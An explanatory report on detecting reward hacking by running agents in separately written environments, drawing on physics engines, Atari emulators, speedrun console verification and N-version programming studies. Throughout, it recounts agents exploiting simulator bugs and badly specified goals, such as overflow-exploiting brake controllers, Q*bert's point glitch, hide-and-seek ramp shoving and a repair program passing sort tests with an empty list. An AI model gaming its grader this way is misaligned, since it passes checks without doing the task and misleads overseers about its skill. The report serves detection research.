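# Cross-checking AI agents in separately built environments to expose strategies that exploit bugs

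## What a second implementation of an environment is, and why one might use it

Developers train and test many AI agents inside software, such as a physics simulator for a robot, a video game, or a walled-off computer on which the agent writes code. The same software scores the agent. Like all software, it has bugs, and an agent that makes many attempts to raise its score sometimes finds a bug that helps and comes to rely on it. A high score is then poor evidence of skill. Developers can check for this by running the same agent in a second version of the software, which other people have written independently, working from the same description. If the second version doesn't have the bug, the score should drop.

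Suppose a programmer wants a simulated two-legged walker to cover as much ground as it can in a fixed time. The simulation runs on a physics engine, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide in small time steps. Engine A stores each speed to a limited number of digits, and when a foot grazes the floor at a shallow angle, it rounds the wrong way, so the body leaves the contact slightly faster than it arrived. The gain from one contact is too small to notice, but training reinforces whatever raises the score. The walker ends up shuffling along in a crouch, grazing the floor at nearly every time step and gaining a little speed each time, until it moves faster than it could with any ordinary gait. The programmer then loads the same walker into engine B, which another team wrote and which rounds correctly. The walker falls over because it no longer gains the extra speed that kept the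 crouch stable.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who breed designs and controllers by simulated evolution, and one of these stories describes a similar, real case. Karl Sims was evolving swimming creatures in a simulator that used a simple method for stepping motion forward in time. The method worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors at high ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, which gave them "free energy" from the errors and propelled them quickly through the water.

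### The terms

The walker's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses each action based on what the walker senses. The *environment* is everything the policy acts on and gets its score from: the engine, the floor, the simulated body and the code that measures distance. The code or model that decides the score, here the distance code, is the *grader* (many papers call it a verifier). A coding agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer system with files and tools, and its grader is often a set of tests run on the finished program.

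Usage varies on whether the grader is part of the environment. Barber and Denain, who conducted interviews for the research group Epoch AI with people in the business of building environments, count the grader as part of the task an agent receives, and note that older reinforcement-learning usage puts the scoring rule inside the environment. The older usage suits this report better, since a bug in the grader can raise a score just as a bug in the simulated physics can.

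A *specification* describes what an environment should do: bodies obey Newton's laws, feet grip the floor with a given friction, and the score is the distance covered. An *implementation* is a body of code written to meet that specification. Engines A and B, each with the walker and the scoring rule set up in it, are two implementations of one specification. Robotics researchers already work with such pairs. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) keeps a set of common control tasks and changes the physics engine that simulates them.

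*Bug exploitation* means scoring by using a fault in an implementation, where the code's behaviour departs from the specification. *Reward hacking* is the wider class of scoring well without doing the intended task, whether through a code fault or a badly stated goal. *Cross-checking* means running one policy, or grading one piece of work, in two or more separately built implementations and comparing the results.

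A second implementation helps when watching the agent takes too long or reveals too little. A person can often spot the walker's exploit by eye, because a crouching shuffle looks odd. But watching every policy takes time, and in many environments there is nothing so obvious to see. Software testers have a similar problem. In *Differential Testing for Software*, an account of testing compilers, McKeeman (1998) called evaluating a test's result the "ugliest problem in testing", because nobody can work out beforehand what a complex program ought to produce. A second program gives the tester something to compare with, even when no one knows the right answer.

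Robots can also be tested in the physical world, where a gait that works only in a simulator sooner or later fails. Because robot trials are slow and expensive, *SimEX* (2026), a paper on coding agents that write and repair robot programs, uses an "independently implemented simulator" in place of the robot. A game or a coding task has no physical counterpart to test against. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a post on how learning agents exploit simulators, argues that the mismatch between simulator and reality blocks some of the worst exploits in robotics, while in digital tasks the simulation is the real thing. If that is right, a second implementation might give digital tasks some of the mismatch that robotics already has.

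### Code faults, badly stated goals and legitimate surprises

A surprisingly high score can come about in three quite different ways, and a second implementation bears on only one of them directly.

An agent's high score can come from a fault in the environment's code. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck, and got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously early. The controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have wrecked the plane. The overflow isn't part of the specification of a landing, so a simulator that stored forces differently would very likely have given the same controllers terrible scores.

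A second implementation can expose a bug but not a badly stated goal, because every faithful implementation rewards the same behavior. When Sims rewarded simulated land creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that scored well by falling over. The simulated gravity was correct, so they would have fallen in other physics engines too. Sims had to change the scoring procedure, giving the creatures time to settle before their motion counted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down. In another of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, a program-repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order.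 The repaired program always returned an empty list, which a second set of tests written carefully from the same requirement would also accept.

Finally, the strategy can be a good one that nobody thought of. Krakovna and colleagues give the standard example, Move 37 in the match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game, and any correct Go program would accept it. A language model can even lose points for such a strategy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking rules and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the user.

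Most published classifications don't separate code faults from loosely specified goals. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for both the flipped block and a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground through a simulator bug. They attribute both to a wrong assumption in the design of the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and its implementation, which also covers both kinds of flaw. These definitions are useful for judging whether a score is valid, but they are too broad for cross-checking, which can only find discrepancies between two bodies of code.

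*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection of anecdotes, separates flawed objectives from weaknesses in the environment, but it sometimes classifies a case by how the researchers fixed it. For example, agents playing hide-and-seek on an endless floor learned to run away forever. The paper classifies this as an environmental weakness because the researchers added walls as well as a penalty.

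It is sometimes hard to tell a fault in an implementation from a bad goal. William Punch, working with physicists, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and their collaborators asked why the physics model had not caught the case. A second implementation might well have exposed the error if the published energy formula forbade the overlap and the first program left that part out. If the formula itself allowed the overlap, every program written from it would allow it too.

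The difference between a bad goal and a legitimate surprise lies in what people wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, and they count this gait as valid. They were searching for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and this one filled the case in which no foot ever did. Dharna and colleagues also searched across amounts of foot contact, but they list a humanoid that fell down and glided along on its hips as an exploit. A second physics engine would probably reproduce both gaits, unless the gliding depends on a quirk in how the first engine computes friction. It could settle that question, but it can't determine whether gliding should count as walking.

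### The argument for cross-checking

Write J_A for the average score a policy earns in implementation A, and J_B for its average in B. For a policy π that collects rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to the last step T of a trial,

J_A(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with π acting in A,

where E stands for the average over starting positions and over chance events during the trial. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, define nearly the same quantity, with later rewards counting for less, as a function of the policy's parameters and of the environment's settings, such as masses and friction. A and B differ in their code, which no list of settings captures.

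In practice, a tester estimates both averages from repeated trials, and a drop is meaningful only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between trials. The scoring rule also has to stay the same. *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots in simulation, runs one frozen policy on two simulators and keeps the reward weights from the policy's training simulator, so that any change in score comes from the simulator. If the suspected fault is in the grader, the second grader has to apply the same rule with separately written code, because copied code would carry over the fault.

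The argument then runs from four premises to a conclusion.

1. The strategy's score depends on a fault in the implementation where the agent found it.
2. The other implementation does not share that fault.
3. A strategy that exploits no bug scores about as well in both implementations.
4. The policy can run in both implementations and behaves in the same way in both.

Conclusion: a large fall from J_A to J_B is a sign of bug exploitation.

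A tester wants to know whether the first premise holds for a particular policy. It holds only if the policy's score depends on a bug, so the presence of a bug is not enough. Lehman and colleagues report that a latent bug had switched off the main motor of a simulated robot arm. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back so that the whole robot swung round. It succeeded despite the bug, so repairing the motor would not have removed a source of points.

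If the second premise fails, the two implementations have a *shared fault*, which makes both go wrong on the same input. This can happen when two teams misread the same sentence of a specification or build on the same library. An exploit that relies on the shared fault keeps J_B high, so it goes unnoticed.

When the third premise fails, the result is a *false alarm*, a strategy that fails in B although it exploits no bug in A. Muratore and colleagues list ordinary reasons why physics engines disagree, including different numerical solvers and different models of friction and contact. More generally, McKeeman points out that two programs can produce different results and both be correct wherever the specification leaves a choice open. Lehman and colleagues include a story that shows how this could cause a false alarm. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a logic problem with what seemed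 far too few rules. He suspected a bug, but the solution passed when he tested every possible case. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which that logic engine evaluated them. It might well fail in an engine that used a different order, and a tester would then mistake this undocumented dependence for an exploit.

The fourth premise fails if, for example, engine B outputs the knee angle where the policy expects the hip angle. The walker then falls over for reasons unrelated to bugs in A. Cross-checking finished work avoids much of this problem, since a second grader can score a coding agent's program without running the agent again.

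A little probability makes clear how the premises support the word "sign". By Bayes' rule,

odds of exploitation after a fall = odds before × P(fall, if exploiting) / P(fall, if not exploiting).

The second premise keeps the upper probability high and the third and fourth keep the lower one small, but these aims conflict. In each pair of simulators in SimEX, the physics code, contact solvers, assets, rendering and system parameters all differ. These differences make a shared fault less likely, but they also give a policy that exploits no bugs many more ways to fail. The ideal second implementation would have the same specification as the first but share none of its code, and real pairs only approximate that.

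### Four related practices

Each part of this approach has been used before. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote among their outputs so that the majority overrides a fault in any one program. Differential testing gives the same inputs to several comparable programs, either existing or newly written, and treats each disagreement as a possible bug. Domain randomization varies settings such as friction and mass in a single simulator during training so that a policy cannot depend on their exact values, but it does not change the simulator's code. Sim-to-sim transfer runs a trained policy in another simulator, as *Booster Lab* (2026) does with controllers for humanoid robots before testing them on hardware.

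## Video games and game engines: which exploits belong to one implementation

An agent that plays an old console game on a modern computer acts through several layers of software, each written by different people. The *emulator* imitates the console's hardware so that the computer can run the game. The *game program* is the original code, copied unchanged from the cartridge into a file. Newer games and robot simulations often use a game engine or physics engine, shared with many other programs, to compute motion and collisions. Researchers then add a goal, usually the game's own score. A second implementation can expose a fault only if somebody has rewritten the layer that contains it.

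| Layer with the fault | What has to be different in the second implementation |
| --- | --- |
| Emulator | The emulator, or use the original console |
| Game program | The game's own code |
| Game engine or physics engine | The engine under the game or simulation |
| Goal | Nothing helps |

So a tester needs to know both that a score depends on a fault, as the first premise requires, and which layer the fault is in.

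### Q\*bert: a bug on the cartridge

In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the color of each one while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play the Atari version and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy. In each round, it made 798 copies of a neural network with random changes to the weights, played a game with each copy, and averaged the best 50 to form the next network. The network's only input was the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, in stacks of four frames.

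One of the agents completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game should have moved to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the agent gained points quickly, reaching almost a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the reason was "unknown to us". Lehman and colleagues, who include two of those three researchers, put the previous best score at around 24,000. They add that even the developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug.

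The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. The researchers ran the same network 30 times, varying only how long it sat idle at the start, and 22 of the games ended with a low score. The mean was 263,242 points and the standard deviation 433,050. A few trials in a second implementation could therefore easily mislead a tester. If that implementation had the same bug and the agent triggered it just as often, five trials would all end with low scores about 21% of the time, since (22/30)⁵ ≈ 0.21, and the exploit would seem not to work there. With ten trials the chance falls to about 4.5%.

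Players soon asked whether the bug was in the game or in the emulator. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, one player tried the trick, failed, and suspected the emulator. Another pointed out that the research software used an old version of Stella, an Atari emulator. A few weeks later, gsampson35 reported reproducing the glitch on a real console and posted a video. FujiSkunk remembered running into the same bug years earlier, often enough to be sure that it wasn't a random hardware failure. These are hobbyists' reports, and nobody in the thread had traced the bug to particular lines of code. But a glitch that appears on the console can't come from the emulator, so the fault is almost certainly in the game program.

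A second emulator would therefore not have helped, because it would run the same faulty cartridge program. The more accurate the emulator, the more faithfully it would reproduce the bug. Even emulators developed by independent teams can share every fault in the game. To expose this bug, a tester needs a separately programmed version of Q\*bert.

Such a version exists, because the Atari game is a port of an arcade game. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original. He said he wasn't familiar with the ported code, but "I don't think you'd see the same behaviour in the arcade version." He was guessing, and running the agent on the arcade game wouldn't show whether he was right, because the fourth premise fails for this pair. The agent learned from the Atari's screen, and the arcade machine draws a different picture,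 so the agent would probably play badly there with or without the bug.

Another agent in the same experiment learned to jump off the pyramid repeatedly to lure an enemy off with it. Published accounts differ on why this works. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues call it a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life, and FujiSkunk describes something similar. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the game's rules are too generous, and the trick would also work in a faithful rewrite. If Lehman and colleagues are right, a rewrite would probably stop it. It is safer to leave this exploit unclassified.

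Emulator faults can also distort scores when the agent isn't exploiting anything. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that when the score in Asterix reached one million, the emulator returned a reward of minus one million, which reset the agent's total to zero. The recorded scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. The same thing happened in Video Pinball and Defender. A weaker agent could therefore record a higher score than a stronger one, so a low score in one implementation may be due to an emulator fault.

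### Replaying recorded games on real consoles

Hobbyists who make tool-assisted speedruns have been cross-checking emulators for years. To make one, a player plans a playthrough in an emulator one frame at a time and saves it as a file of button presses. The website TASVideos publishes these runs, and its rules forbid techniques that are "only possible due to emulation bugs". To test whether a run works on a real console, members use a small device that feeds the recorded button presses to the console with much more precise timing than a person could manage. TASVideos calls this console verification.

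The console is an unusually good second implementation because it is also the specification that an emulator is meant to match. If the two behave differently when the replay device and starting conditions are correct, the error is in the emulator.

In May 2014, morningpee's *Submission #4310* presented a run of the Atari submarine game Seaquest that reached the maximum score of 999,999. It used a glitch that kept an enemy from disappearing, so the player kept scoring from contact with it. Alyosha, an emulator developer on the site that published the run, later tried to reproduce the glitch. He wrote in *Seaquest* that he had been totally unable to, and that he had found no evidence of it working on a console. In *Impossible TASes*, he wrote that the glitch doesn't exist in reality. People had assumed for three years that the run was correct.

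In *Submission #7064*, Lobsterzelda traces the glitch to a bug in BizHawk, the emulator morningpee used, and offers a new run of just over 17 minutes without the glitch.

Seaquest is the strongest case here for cross-checking. The score depended on a fault in one emulator, and the trick failed on the console, which didn't have that fault. But nobody made the comparison for three years. Alyosha's explanation is that people rarely think about an emulator's accuracy as long as the result "looks right". He found a similar problem in a run of Paperboy on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). The game picks the customers' houses according to the time since power-on, and the emulator got that time so wrong that it produced a street no real console would show.

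Mega Man, another NES game, looked like the next case. A published run used a trick that works only if a hardware signal interrupts the game at one exact moment while it is switching between sections of its memory, so that it carries on with the wrong section loaded. Players already knew that the run failed at this trick on a console. Alyosha replayed it on BizHawk, a more accurate emulator than the one used for the original run, and it failed in the same way because the interrupt arrived two instructions too early. It also failed on a third emulator, Mesen.

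A tester would probably have put Mega Man in the same category as Seaquest on that evidence. Feos, a site administrator, objected that a near miss doesn't make the trick impossible, and that a different arrangement of objects on the screen might restore the timing. Earlier in the thread, feos had recalled that the trick's discoverer once modified the game to recreate the necessary conditions, and that this version had worked from a cartridge on real hardware. Alyosha later found a new setup with which the trick worked on both BizHawk and Mesen.

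The first failure was a false alarm. The recorded button presses depended on one emulator's timing, but the trick depends on a weakness in Mega Man's own code, which every copy of the game contains. A failed replay doesn't show whether the trick or only the recording depends on the emulator, partly because a recording can't react. Once the game is a frame late, every later button press arrives at the wrong moment. A policy that watches the screen can sometimes correct for a small delay, but Q\*bert's 22 low scores came from such a policy when only the wait at the start changed.

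### How reliable console replay has become

Console replay has improved much since those discussions, but only for some machines. Alyosha and Bigbass, who both replay runs on real hardware, report their progress in a forum thread. At the start of 2024, Alyosha wrote that replays of NES runs made on an accurate emulator had come to fail far less often than they succeeded. By the end of 2025, members had verified 516 of the site's current runs, 83 more than a year earlier.

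Coverage is uneven across consoles. In a breakdown from shortly before, when the total was 502, the NES accounted for 302 runs, the Game Boy and Game Boy Color for 98, and the Game Boy Advance for 74. The Super Nintendo had 10, the Nintendo 64 had 4, and the Atari 2600, the console of Q\*bert and Seaquest, had one. These totals aren't success rates, since nobody has tried most of the runs.

A failed replay on the Super Nintendo or Nintendo 64 is weak evidence that a run exploits anything. On the Super Nintendo, replay often fails at random, very likely because the audio chip's clock varies, so the same recording can give different results on the same console. Alyosha wrote at the end of 2025 that progress there needs a modified console or a playback device that adapts to the clock. With the Nintendo 64, he couldn't yet separate the emulator's errors from the console's own randomness.

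Even on the easier machines, failures have many causes. Alyosha, in *Console De-Verified*, started a list of runs that went wrong on a console, and other members added what they had found:

- Some games take their random numbers from memory that the console leaves unset at power-on. One player's run worked only after he had used another cartridge to put the right values there. The emulator always starts with the same values, so the problem had never shown up.
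- Two Game Boy runs failed because of small errors in the timing of the button presses. They worked once someone had corrected the conversion from the emulator's clock to the replay device's.
- A run of Wario Land II finished a level by leaving its boundaries. Two emulators allowed this and the console didn't, because neither emulator correctly reproduced what happens when the game reads video memory at one particular instant.

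The unset memory can make an honest run fail, which is a problem for the third premise. The timing errors belong under the fourth, because the console wasn't receiving the same input. Wario Land II is the most worrying of the three for anyone relying on only two emulators, because the two agreed with each other and were both wrong. In another Game Boy game, runs on the two emulators matched to the clock cycle, but the console still behaved differently. The cause was an obscure case in how the hardware draws moving objects, and establishing what the console does required new test programs. Two developers can easily make the same mistake about hardware behavior that no one has worked out.

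Members of TASVideos don't treat every mismatch as cheating. RetroEdit, a reviewer on the site, explains in the same discussion that the rule forbids exploiting emulation bugs but allows imperfect timing. A judge decides whether the emulator's error matters. TASVideos describes a Sonic Advance run that needed one extra frame to work on the console, and a Super Mario Advance 4 run that needed ten extra frames in its loading screens. Neither would count as an exploit of the emulator, but an automatic comparison of the original files would have failed both.

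### Physics engines

Separately written physics engines are easier to find than separately written versions of an Atari game, and many of the best-known exploits rely on bugs in the physics. The twitching swimmers are one example. In another, Karl Sims's evolved creatures exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it struck itself in a certain way. This scored well because Sims was rewarding jumps. After he patched the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

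Lehman and colleagues describe another exploit, which appeared when Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computer time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that such bodies were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine pushed them out again. Each push added energy, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping at the ground and changed the calculation of the time step.

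A simulator without that shortcut would probably have made the vibrating robots stop. But all such simulators advance time in steps, and one whose steps were too long for another reason might also have let the cells sink in. Even entirely new code can contain the same approximation.

In NERO, a video game in which players train a team of robots, the robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls. Instead, they evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine that NERO ran on. If another team had rewritten NERO from scratch but also used Torque, their version could have had the same bug.

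The exploited bug can also be in an opponent's code. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many of its games by requesting moves so far away that the other programs ran out of memory and crashed. The rules and scoring were not at fault, and the strategy would have been worthless against an opponent that handled memory better.

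In all of these stories the score depended on a bug, as the first premise requires. But they don't test cross-checking, because the researchers repaired their own simulators and didn't try the creatures in another one. We can only guess how far the scores would have fallen there.

### Hide-and-seek: several layers in one experiment

A single experiment can contain exploits of more than one layer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Both teams could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The MuJoCo engine simulated the physics.

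After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers call box surfing. Baker and colleagues attribute this to a movement rule they wrote, although it looks like a failure of the physics. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the rule lets it do so even when it is off the ground, so if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The rule does not depend on MuJoCo, so agents could presumably surf in any engine if the programmers kept the rule.

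Whether box surfing is a bug depends on the specification. If the specification lets agents push themselves at any time, surfing is legal and every correct implementation allows it. If it limits agents to walking, the code that allows surfing is faulty, and a second team might have written it differently. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and mention inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately.

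OpenAI's announcement of the work also distinguishes exploits of the environment that researchers build from exploits of the physics engine. Packt Hub's summary of the announcement reports that hiders learned to "abuse contact physics" to remove the ramps that seekers needed to climb over walls. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, the hiders shoved the ramps through the walls. Any sensible specification would forbid a solid object from passing through a solid wall, and an engine that handles contact differently might well have prevented this exploit.

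Seekers also found a way to launch themselves upward with a ramp. None of these accounts gives the cause, which could be either a contact error or ordinary momentum in an odd setting. Running away forever on the endless floor did not depend on the engine, since a new engine with the old reward would have let the agents run just as far. Of the behaviors that OpenAI found surprising, the removal of the ramps is the only one that the sources clearly attribute to the physics, and the only one that changing the engine could be expected to catch.

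### When the goal is wrong, or nobody has written it down

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize the game score. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

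The program was working as intended, since the targets were supposed to reappear and be worth points. The agent would have done equally well in a second team's version, and a tester who took the matching results as proof that the agent could race would be worse off than one who had just watched it.

OpenAI suggests that training on many racing games might help, because an agent could infer from them that finishing matters. These games have different scoring rules, so comparing them could reveal a bad rule that comparing two copies of CoastRunners could not. OpenAI warns that the agent might still draw the wrong conclusion.

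The ice hockey game NHL 26 has no written standard to compare against. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the game company Electronic Arts trained agents to find weaknesses in its computer-controlled goalie. Each agent faced the goalie alone and earned a reward for scoring. It used the same controls as a human player, and the researchers smoothed and slowed its actions so that it couldn't win through superhuman reactions.

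Agents trained in the ordinary way kept finding the same weaknesses. In 20 separate runs, 9 agents settled on one kind of shot and 11 on another, all from similar positions. The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave each new agent no reward for repeating an earlier agent's type of shot from within two meters of the same spot. Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single computer and produced ten different ways to score. When the researchers first showed such results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The experiment had used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

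The weakness is in the game's code for the goalie, so in principle a separately written goalie would expose it. But goalies written by different teams let in different shots, so an agent that had learned to beat the first goalie fairly would also score less against the second. A drop in scoring would therefore be weak evidence of an exploit. Electronic Arts has its playtesters judge whether each strategy is a good way to score or a flaw. Fuchs and colleagues don't think this could be decided in advance, because exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

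## N-version programming: whether separately built programs share faults

A second implementation can expose an exploit only if it doesn't share the fault that the exploit uses. This is the second premise, and it failed for Wario Land II, where two emulators agreed with each other and were both wrong. One case doesn't establish a rate, but since the 1980s software engineers have been measuring how often separately built programs share faults, because a well-known method of building very reliable software depends on the answer.

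In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, N teams each write a complete program from the same specification without talking to each other. Each team preferably uses its own algorithms and programming language. The system runs all the programs on every input and acts on the majority's answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct programs outvote the faulty one.

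Suppose each program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and that one program's failure makes another's no more likely. A system of three programs then lacks a correct majority only when at least two of them fail:

P(system fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each of the three programs fails on one input in a thousand (p = 0.001), the system fails on about three in a million.

When two programs disagree, there is no majority to settle which is right, but the disagreement can still warn of a fault. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Cross-checking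 is closer to these systems than to voting, and software testers also compare programs without taking a vote. In all these uses, the danger is that the programs go wrong together. If failures are independent and each program fails on one input in a thousand, both fail on one input in a million.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It bases this decision on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier project that used the same problem had run into ambiguities in it.

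Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal. They were told not to discuss it with each other. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

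The programs were good. Six of them never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. (Some later accounts say that 24 programs had failures, but the table in the 1986 paper lists 21.)

From the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, one can calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails),

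where P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 inputs out of the million. The observed number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

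It would be natural to blame a shared teacher or a badly worded specification. But every common fault in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and in their opinion none came from the specification. They describe two of these faults:

- The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. It can do this from the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student checked for only one of these cases. The oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.
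- Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but with limited precision it sometimes does. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Two programs can contain the same mistake and still fail on mostly different inputs, depending on the surrounding code. This helps cross-checking, because comparing their outputs will still show a difference on most of the inputs where either program fails.

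The published counts also show how often programs shared a failure, which bears more directly on the second premise than the test statistic does. For a randomly chosen failure of one program, a program picked at random from the other 26 failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures were independent. Joint failures were therefore about 36 times more common than independence predicts, but the second program was still right on 98% of the inputs where the first was wrong.

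Pairs varied widely around that average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Comparing the two would have revealed these failures only where their wrong answers differed. Comparing program 8 with any of the six programs that never failed would have revealed all 323.

Avizienis and several of his former students objected to this result, arguing that the programming methods had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In one of their own projects, teams wrote six programs in six languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance. Only one pair of these faults was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two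 programs fail on the same input. They also point to a NASA project that used a method close to the one the critics recommended. Its researchers ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on the question of independence, since the critics had published no statistical test of their own.

### Why programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that failures can be related even if the programmers never influenced each other, because some inputs are harder than others.

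Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

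E[θ]² is the probability that both programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose, for example, that θ = 0.01 for every input. Each program fails 1% of the time, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0001. Now suppose instead that 2% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. Each program still fails 1% of the time on average, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. But two programs fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, which is fifty times higher, so the average failure rate of single programs is not enough to determine how often two will fail together.

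Dividing by E[θ] gives the chance that a second program fails, given that the first one has:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ²] / E[θ].

This is 0.01 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second. Failures are equally rare in both, but a second implementation is far less useful when all the failures occur on the same hard inputs. A low bug rate is therefore no evidence that the second premise holds.

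Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they assumed distributions they thought reasonable. In one, no programs fail on most inputs and up to 10% fail on a few, with an average failure rate of 0.0002. To fail less than once in a billion inputs, a voting system would then need 17 programs, rather than the five it would need if programs failed independently. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding programs to the vote makes the system more likely to get those inputs wrong.

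One way out is to make the teams work differently on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to different development methods, which might vary in language, tools or testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the result, the probability of a joint failure for methods A and B becomes

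E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, if each method had a separate 2% of hard inputs, the programs would never fail together.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real project. They report a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. An experiment with deliberately planted errors gave a negative correlation, but they call that case rather contrived. A second method can also be so much worse than the first that its extra failures cancel the benefit of being different. With two-out-of-three voting, a mixture of methods can be worse than a single method.

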